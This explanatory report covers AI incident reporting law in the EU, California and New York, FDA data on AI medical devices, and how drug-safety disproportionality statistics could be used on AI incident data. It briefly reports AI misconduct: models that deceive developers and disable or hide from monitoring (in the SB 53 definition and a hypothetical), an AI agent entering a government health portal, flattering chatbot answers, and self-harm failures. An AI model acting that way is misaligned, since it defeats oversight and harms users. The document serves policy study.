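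Dai and colleagues describe a process they call aggregated individual reporting, in which people report specific experiences with one named system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in the combined reports lead to action. Their model is VAERS, the American vaccine database, where an unusual frequency of reports about one vaccine raises concern and no single report is decisive. They contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which sends each complaint about a bank to that bank for a reply. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted.

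The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting system. A developer can look up what changed in a model and fix it, but can also ignore the results. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but has little information beyond the reports. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### What the law requires

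The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, report to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Article 73 deadline is 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

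In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In practice, Article 73 will apply to few systems before those dates. The postponement does not affect the duty on general-purpose models.

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

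- someone accesses, alters or takes a model's parameters without authorization, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside any test meant to bring out such behavior

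A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

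New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, replacing an earlier version's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office may accept federal rules as a substitute.

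| | US drug reports | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Drug companies | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; later, high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What is urgent | Events that are serious and not on the label | Serious incidents, defined by harm done | Critical safety incidents | Same as California |
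| Deadline | 15 days | General-purpose models: without undue delay. High-risk systems: 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | FDA | AI Office; national authorities for high-risk systems | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Public access | Searchable database | No duty to publish | Closed to records requests; official summary from 2027 | No duty to publish |

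As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that mandates incident reporting specific to AI. The EU passed its law first, and California's duty already applies. Some older product rules also reach AI. According to Gailmard and colleagues, developers of automated driving systems must send US regulators data on accidents within one day, and the FDA requires reports on medical devices whether or not they contain AI. A general-purpose model falls under these rules only when somebody builds it into a product they cover.

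The new laws let the developer decide more than drug rules do. A drug company may not drop a case because it doubts that its drug was responsible. An AI developer must judge whether an event meets a legal definition that depends on factors such as loss of control or increased catastrophic risk, and most of the evidence is in its own records. Under the New York governor's memo on the law, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour reporting period started only when the developer had determined that an incident occurred. The memo also allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party had modified the model, which is common with open-weight models.

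Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both states. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's form will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list has no entry for a victim, which even a minimal drug report must include. This makes sense because the law covers some events that harm no one. The list also has no separate entry for the model's version or for what the user asked it to do, so investigators will often need to ask for these details later.

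Researchers will see little of what is reported. In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. The legislature and the governor receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reported. In 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing a report on the incidents. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed are more open than these.

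### Dangerous abilities that have harmed nobody

Suppose a user finds a way to prompt a released model to write working attacks on hospital computers. The user tells the developer, which confirms the finding, and nobody has carried out an attack. The incident rules in the EU, California and New York laws do not require the developer to report this. The EU's definition of an incident requires an event that led to harm. California and New York share a four-part definition. Three parts require death, injury or other harm, and the fourth requires a model that deceived its own developer.

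The deception clause covers some events that hurt no one. If a model doing ordinary work disabled its monitoring software and hid this from the developer, the developer might have to report it. The same behavior would not count in a test designed to provoke it. An ability to design a weapon or break into a network would not count either, however dangerous, if the model was only doing what its user asked.

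Other duties in these laws come closer to covering dangerous abilities that have not harmed anyone. California makes large frontier developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to bill text quoted by the law firm Sidley. These summaries could describe such an ability, but they deal with use inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, asks providers to keep collecting and analyzing information after release. It also asks them to update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A newly found ability could trigger an update, though the provider decides whether the finding is important enough.

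Drug law's nearest counterpart is the "unexpected" reaction. This category works because a company can compare every report with one public document, the label. Gailmard and colleagues mention the category but do not build on it. An AI version would need a similar baseline. California and New York already require large developers to publish transparency reports that summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. A regulator could treat an ability that goes beyond the published assessment as unexpected and ask for a report within days, but neither state uses the reports that way. The drug rule itself would have to be broadened to cover the hospital example, because it applies only after something has happened to a patient.

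Other fields do collect reports of events that harmed nobody. American pilots and air traffic controllers must report near collisions in the air. The FDA requires medical device makers to report a malfunction that hurt no one if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such reports about a system that relays patients' heart-monitor alarms to hospital staff. Both times, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. No severe harm followed, but another failure could be fatal.

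A rule like the FDA's would probably cover a safeguard that stops working, because a filter that lets through what it should block has malfunctioned. It would be less likely to cover a new ability, because a model that writes working attack code when given a better prompt has followed its instructions well, and the developer may have been trying to make it better at programming.

The gap also affects real events. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Australia had no mandatory AI incident reporting in May, according to a survey by Mengesha and colleagues. OpenAI is based in California, where an intrusion that injures nobody would not by itself count as a critical safety incident. Even if this one had counted, the report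 would ordinarily have gone to a California state office, not to the agency that ran the portal.

Laws on data breaches cover some intrusions of this kind. Europe's data protection regulation, for example, gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. But that duty falls on whoever controls the data, and an organization can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. The AI laws have the same weakness for developers. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't push a company to look for incidents. Automatic monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

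### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA's device rules provide the longest record of mandatory reporting for AI products. The agency had authorized 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024. Babic and colleagues set out to study the reports on roughly that group, and their final data linked 823 devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, but their breakdown by product type shows a wider spread. The two products may not be worse than others, since their makers may report more carefully and nobody knows how often people use each device.

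Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than in reports on devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The categories were unreliable too. Of the 943 reports, 91 percent were categorized as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not to blame. Another report recorded an injury after software for analyzing blood flow to the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease, but the company traced the error to one of its analysts. Several reported malfunctions of the glucose monitor were mistakes by users, such as testing with an expired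 strip.

Better forms would still miss failures that can only be seen across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool is badly wrong, but a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy, so a doctor who sees one healthy patient has nothing to report. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of users would go unreported for the same reason. To catch such errors, somebody has to compare many outputs with what turned out to be true. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send regulators an update every three months on changes in their training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance.

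Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined how often reports accompany a recall. They searched for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024 in its report database and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorization. Neither source mentioned 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, and a company can also find a fault through its own testing before a customer notices. A mention in both sources was a strong warning, as companies recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both.

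## Finding a signal in a mass of reports

EudraVigilance received almost 1.8 million reports in 2025, too many for anyone to read and notice that one rare illness keeps turning up with one drug. Regulators therefore use a calculation to choose which reports people should read first. The usual calculation looks for disproportionality, meaning that an effect makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. It doesn't require knowing how many people took each drug, so it looks promising for AI, where usage figures are scarce.

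A high result is only an alert. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The alert becomes a signal after reviewers have checked that the label doesn't already list the effect and have read the reports behind the number.

### Three measures from one table

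For one drug and one event, an analyst sorts every report in the database into four groups.

| | Event of interest | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* | *c* + *d* |
| Total | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | *N* |

Suppose a database holds 200,000 reports, and 1,000 of them are about a new drug. Liver failure appears in 20 of the new drug's reports and in 1,000 of the other 199,000. Then *a* is 20, *b* is 980, *c* is 1,000 and *d* is 198,000.

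The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of all other reports:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.02 ÷ 0.005025 ≈ 3.98

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = 0.02041 ÷ 0.00505 ≈ 4.04

The two nearly agree here because liver failure is a small part of the reports on either side.

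The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that the analyst would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The new drug has 1 in 200 of all reports, so it should also have about 1 in 200 of the 1,020 reports of liver failure:

*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N* = 1,000 × 1,020/200,000 = 5.1

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5/5.6) ≈ 1.87

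An information component of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports. A value of 1.87 therefore means about 3.7 times as many reports as expected.

The two added halves matter mainly when counts are small. Suppose another drug has 20 reports in the same database, and one of them concerns a disease with 100 reports in all. The expected number is 20 × 100/200,000, or 0.01, so that one report is 100 times the expected number. Adding the halves lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. With 100 reports against one expected, the ratio would also start at 100 but would drop only to 67. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate toward "no difference" when there is little evidence. *Assessment of pancreatitis associated with tocilizumab use*, a study of an arthritis drug, uses it because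 the plain ratio can mislead when the observed or expected number is very low.

Analysts also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval around each measure and usually act on its lower end. For the reporting odds ratio, the interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

When *a* is small, 1/*a* is the largest term under the root, so a few reports give a wide interval with a low lower end. For the information component, *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, approximates the lower end as IC − 3.3(*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2).

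| Measure | Common rule for an alert | New drug in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared at least 4 and three or more reports | 3.98, chi-squared 41 |
| PRR, alternative rule | Lower end above 1, with three or more reports | Lower end 2.57 |
| ROR | Lower end above 1, with three or more reports | Lower end 2.58 |
| IC | Lower end above 0 | Lower end 1.12 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would tend to produce. Some analysts require five reports instead of three.

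The new drug passes every rule, but a drug can pass some rules and fail others. Suppose another drug has only 100 reports in the same database, and three of them are among the database's 1,000 reports of liver failure. Its proportional reporting ratio is 6.0, with a lower end just under 2 and a chi-squared of 8, so it passes both PRR rules. Its information component is 1.8, but the lower end is about −0.3, so that measure raises no alert.

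Researchers sometimes require several measures to agree. *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events*, which concerns the inhaler Spiriva Respimat, counted only events that passed all four of its rules. The fourth used the empirical Bayes geometric mean, another shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports. Requiring all four reduces false alarms, but the measures all use the same reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The combined rule works much like one stricter threshold.

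### How one drug hides another

The 1,000 liver failures among the other drugs may not be spread evenly. Suppose one older drug, well known for damaging the liver, accounts for 800 of them but has only 2,000 reports in total. Without that drug, the comparison group has 200 liver failures in 197,000 reports, or about 0.1 percent, and the new drug's proportional reporting ratio rises from 3.98 to 19.7.

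This effect is called masking, or competition bias. It did not affect the alert in this example, since the new drug passed the rules anyway. If the new drug had 4 liver failures among its 1,000 reports instead of 20, its ratio would be 0.8 with the older drug in the comparison group, which is too low for an alert. Without the older drug, the ratio would be 3.9, which passes both PRR rules in the table.

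Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation without the reports on the drug suspected of masking the signal. That is easy for bleeding, which anticoagulants are well known to cause, and harder for an event with no obvious drug to exclude. How often masking matters depends on the mix of drugs. *A stratification method based on clustering* describes a Chinese database in which two widely used antibiotics, levofloxacin and azithromycin, accounted for 6.18 and 4.35 percent of all reports. Concentration is far greater when researchers compare only a few related drugs. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up 51.3 percent of the comparison pool, so the researchers repeated the analysis against reports on all medicines taken by children. They note that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly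 affects rarely reported events.

### How early and how accurately the methods work

The European Medicines Agency tested its statistical screening on old reports to see whether it would have raised concerns sooner. According to the agency's record of the study, the screening rule required at least three reports and a lower bound above 1 for the proportional reporting ratio. Among reactions reported between September 2003 and March 2007, screening found 53.6 percent earlier than the methods in use at the time, which included clinical trials, active surveillance and companies' periodic safety reports. Those methods were faster for about 20 percent (Macdonald, 2010, *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study*). The study concluded that regulators should combine the older methods with statistical screening, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection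 methods help detect drug safety issues earlier*.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) judges screening methods by timing, sensitivity (the share of real reactions that trigger an alert) and precision (the share of alerts that concern real reactions). If a database contains 100 known reactions, and screening raises 400 alerts of which 60 match them, sensitivity is 60 percent and precision 15 percent. Both figures depend on which known reactions the testers choose and which drugs the database covers, so the guideline treats them as a way to compare methods on one database at one time. Testing against known reactions also leaves out harms that nobody has recognized.

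The formula matters less than the threshold. A low threshold produces more alerts than reviewers can check, while a high one delays or misses real findings. The guideline recommends limiting false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports, because raising the threshold for the ratio would miss reactions that the drug makes only slightly more likely. In EudraVigilance, raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25 percent of the false positives but also lost 12 percent of the true signals that screening had caught early. Precision also tends to fall the longer a drug has been on sale, so an agency might reasonably use a stricter rule for older drugs.

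False alarms are unavoidable because screening makes so many comparisons. The Chinese database contained 37,193 drug-reaction pairs. Even if no drug had caused any reaction, a rule based only on the lower end of a 95 percent interval would flag roughly 2.5 percent of them, or about 930, by chance. The minimum count would remove some of these. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 published studies, most of them using disproportionality, which found that the majority had not dealt adequately with this problem.

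According to the guideline, separate calculations by age group or region improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases. Small databases may not benefit, because each subgroup contains too few cases.

### Why a high ratio is not a risk

Suppose two drugs each have a million users and 20 reports of liver failure. Drug A has 1,000 reports in all, as in the first example, and a ratio of 3.98. Drug B causes a harmless rash that patients often report, so it has 4,000 reports in all. Liver failure makes up 0.5 percent of them, about the same as for other drugs, so its ratio is close to 1. Only drug A triggers an alert, although both drugs have the same number of reported liver failures per user.

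The ratio depends on all the other reports about the drug and about every other drug in the database. It doesn't account for how many people took the drug, and the share of cases that go unreported differs from drug to drug. The ratio may also reflect the patients more than the drug. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, for example, so diabetes drugs can show an excess of pancreatitis that they did not cause. Analysts can limit the comparison to other diabetes drugs, but Cutroneo and colleagues warn that this can hide real harm. A cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart.

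Specialists disagree about how much the size of a ratio reveals. The guideline points to a correlation between disproportionality and the relative risk found in epidemiological studies, which is the risk among people who take a drug divided by the risk among those who don't. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study by Macia-Martinez and colleagues that found this correlation in 15 pairs of drug and event. All 15 had already led to regulatory action in Europe, so the selection favored finding a relationship. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations in such studies as moderate to weak, and would use ratios to rank concerns only where no trial or epidemiological study exists. The evidence supports that limited use, but a ratio of 4 doesn't establish a fourfold risk. Published papers often come close to treating ratios that way. Cutroneo and colleagues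 cite a random sample of 100 disproportionality studies, many of which overstated causal links, compared the safety of different drugs or drew clinical advice from the ratios.

### Trying the method on AI incidents

An analyst could build the same table for AI, with rows for one model and all other models, and columns for one kind of failure and all other failures. The largest public collections are small for this purpose. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports, on October 13, 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Drug analysts screen databases with as few as 500 reports. But if a model accounted for 1 percent of the 1,200 incidents and a kind of failure for another 1 percent, the expected number of incidents involving both would be 0.12. Three incidents, the usual minimum, would be 25 times the expected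 number, so the analyst could not detect a smaller excess.

More records would not solve the other problems. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI received between about 60 and 75 percent of web traffic to the main generative AI services, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If one company's model supplied 60 percent of the reports in a database, its reports of any failure could never exceed 1.67 times the expected number (1/0.6), even if every report of that failure concerned that model. The information component would stay below 0.74, however serious the failure. The proportional reporting ratio has no such ceiling, since it compares the model only with its rivals. But when a rival was tested, the dominant model would make up most of the comparison group and could mask the rival's failures, as methylphenidate threatened to do among the ADHD drugs.

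Disproportionality can also miss a fault that most products share. The European guideline assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse range of medicines, most of which don't cause the event. Developers train large language models in similar ways on overlapping data, and the models share many faults. If dangerous medical advice made up 2 percent of the reports about each of five chatbots, each would have a ratio of 1 compared with the others, and none would trigger an alert.

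The row labels are also unstable. A tablet sold in 2025 has the same ingredient as one sold in 2024, but a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers a series of different models. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in conversations about suicide or self-harm about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. A single ratio for 2025 would combine three products. Separate rows for each version would be more accurate, but each would hold fewer reports.

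The columns need a shared list of events. The guideline lists a scheme for classifying events and products as a precondition for automated screening, and drug databases have the MedDRA vocabulary. Abraham and colleagues had a language model sort the incidents by the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks. This gives one database consistent labels, but it does not give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. Mengesha and colleagues checked their automated sorting against a panel of people on two questions. The automated decisions fell within the range of disagreement among the human judges, but the team says the check had too few data points to be a proper test.

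News stories cause a different problem, because one story can cover many cases and several stories can cover the same case. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The total number of harms described in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters on several platforms. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A two-by-two table filled from these entries would mostly reflect how newspapers cover the subject.

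For hosted models, an analyst might do better to compare reports about the versions before and after an update. Suppose the old version drew 10,000 reports, 100 of them complaining of flattery, and the new one drew 500, 40 of them about flattery. The share of flattery complaints would have risen from 1 to 8 percent, a ratio of 8. Because each product would be compared only with itself, neither a dominant rival nor a fault common to all chatbots would hide the change.

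The European guideline similarly suggests watching for sudden changes in reporting on drugs, which may reveal a manufacturing fault, growing abuse or new off-label use. It cautions that few people have tested how well this works and that publicity alone can cause a jump in reports. How often reports are checked would matter too. OpenAI reversed its flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 within days, while tests of methods for screening drug reports have used monthly intervals. Drug regulators do check more often during intensive vaccination campaigns.

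### Miles driven and code bookmarked

When analysts have a denominator, they can calculate a rate and don't need disproportionality. Self-driving cars are the clearest example in AI. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much a database built from news reveals.

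They compared the collisions with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for delays of up to six months in press coverage did not produce a significant correlation.

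Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemic monitoring, which run from no evidence of harm through rapid expansion to rare and controlled. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

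Adjusting for miles driven changed the result only a little. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. Their estimate of the decline has a p-value of 0.274, so a slope at least this steep would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. The incidents also come from the news-based database, which had proved a poor guide to collisions. The state's collision count divided by miles would be a better measure.

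Abraham and colleagues use expert judgment to make up for weak data. They read the news reports, deliberately leaving out the official collision data, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the start of Cruise's operations there in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. However, they already knew the history of the industry, so the exercise doesn't show that experts could spot such changes as they happen. They also acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

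Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) have no equivalent of miles driven, because nobody records how many people make them or how often. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted "stars", the bookmarks that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, for eight deepfake tools. They halved each star's weight every 24 months and adjusted for public interest as measured by Google searches. In the raw figures, incidents surged in 2023. After the adjustments, the increase began in March 2022 and lasted until the data ended in September 2025.

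The result held when the researchers changed the half-life and other settings, but every check used the same eight projects, and none could test whether stars follow the number of deepfakes people make. A star shows that somebody found a project interesting, but not whether they ever ran the program, and star counts leave out people who use a commercial website. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

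Chatbots fall between these two cases, since their developers know how much people use them but publish only fragments of that data. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the rate of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that percentage to estimates of the number of Americans who use any chatbot.

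| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired answers per conversation | 60% | 33% |

By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations grew. The incident count alone would have suggested only that the problem was getting worse. But the falling rate depends on OpenAI's own figures for undesired answers. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the first row by those figures to get the second, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. OpenAI had measured the figures on "challenging" conversations, so they may overstate failures in ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the usage estimates, the chance that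 harm per conversation had fallen while use grew was 58.6 percent. In 31.6 percent of their simulations, they could not classify the trend.

The method gave no answer for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported.

### Data that would make the statistics usable

Better records could supply most of what a two-by-two table needs. Each report would describe one experience of one user and name the product, the model version and the date. A regulator or standards body would publish a list of failures, with definitions, and trained coders would apply it. The European guideline treats two terms in such a list as one if a person reporting a single case, without a specialist's opinion, could not reasonably be expected to choose between them. Under that test, "flattery" and "agreeing with false beliefs" would probably count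 as one term.

The table also needs reports of ordinary problems. Liver failure stands out at 2 percent of a drug's reports only because the other 98 percent describe rashes, headaches and nausea. California and New York ask developers to report a few kinds of extreme event, and a database of those alone would have almost no other events for comparison. A voluntary channel for users' everyday complaints would supply the ordinary reports, and it would have to cover many products from many companies.

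To measure how many real problems a screening rule catches and how many of its alerts are false, somebody would have to assemble a set of known AI failures with the dates on which developers confirmed them. The flattery update could be one entry.

Calculating rates also requires the number of uses. A developer of a hosted model could use its existing logs to publish the monthly number of conversations with each version, divided by broad type of use, such as programming or health advice. For harms that are too private for people to report, or so common that individual reports add little, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys along with data from the companies. For an open-weight model running on private machines, a survey may be the only way to estimate the number of uses.

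## Testing whether a signal is real

A signal does not establish that the drug causes the illness. To find out, assessors examine individual cases, and researchers compare people who take the drug with people who don't. AI developers can also test a signal by running the same model again under different conditions. This shows how the model behaves, but only studies of people can show how that behavior affects them.

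### Judging one case

An assessor first checks that the reaction began after the patient took the drug, and within a period that makes sense for that kind of harm. The assessor then looks for other causes, such as an infection, another medicine or the disease being treated. The assessor also checks whether the patient improved after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the problem returned when the patient took it again (rechallenge). A reaction that fades and then returns with the drug is strong evidence, because coincidence would have to explain both changes.

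Assessors use standard methods so that different people reach similar verdicts. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, names the Naranjo scale and a system from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre as the most widely used. The table applies the Naranjo scale, as set out in *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, to the earlier example of a man with liver damage, assuming he recovered after he stopped the drug and tests ruled out hepatitis and other causes.

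| Question | Yes | No | Liver case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: 2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: 1 |
| Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain the event? | −1 | +2 | No: 2 |
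| Did it return after a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not measured: 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes: 1 |

A drug is rated a definite cause at 9 or more points, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. The man's case has 6 points, so it is rated probable. If nobody had tested him for other causes, it would have 4 points and be rated only possible.

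The WHO system uses descriptions instead of points. Its categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, plus two for cases that lack information. To be rated certain, a case needs plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after dechallenge and, if necessary, a positive rechallenge. A probable rating doesn't require the rechallenge. If another disease or drug could also explain the event, the case is rated possible at most.

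Both methods depend on facts that are often missing. Doctors seldom attempt a rechallenge after a serious reaction, since it could kill the patient. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital. For four of the scale's ten questions, the answer was "unknown" more than 85 percent of the time. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* covers 52 reactions at an Ethiopian hospital. The result of a rechallenge was unknown for 80 percent of them and the result of a dechallenge for 54 percent. Assessors rated the drug as a possible cause of 33 of the reactions and a doubtful cause of 18.

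### Vioxx and heart attacks

Judging cases one by one is a poor way to tell whether a drug causes a common illness. Suppose a 74-year-old with high blood pressure has a heart attack while taking a painkiller. The Naranjo scale, which rates how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction, gives 2 points for timing and 1 for objective evidence, and takes off 1 for other possible causes. The total would be 2 whether or not the painkiller was to blame. Stopping the drug wouldn't help show the cause, because a heart attack can't be undone. Doctors who treated heart attacks in people taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) faced this problem.

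Rofecoxib blocks COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation. Older painkillers such as naproxen also block a related enzyme that protects the stomach, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. The FDA approved rofecoxib on May 20, 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to test whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. It gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day or 500 milligrams of naproxen twice a day. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems. But 0.5 percent of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. If the groups were equal in size, that means about 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

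VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Its investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five, far more than aspirin does.

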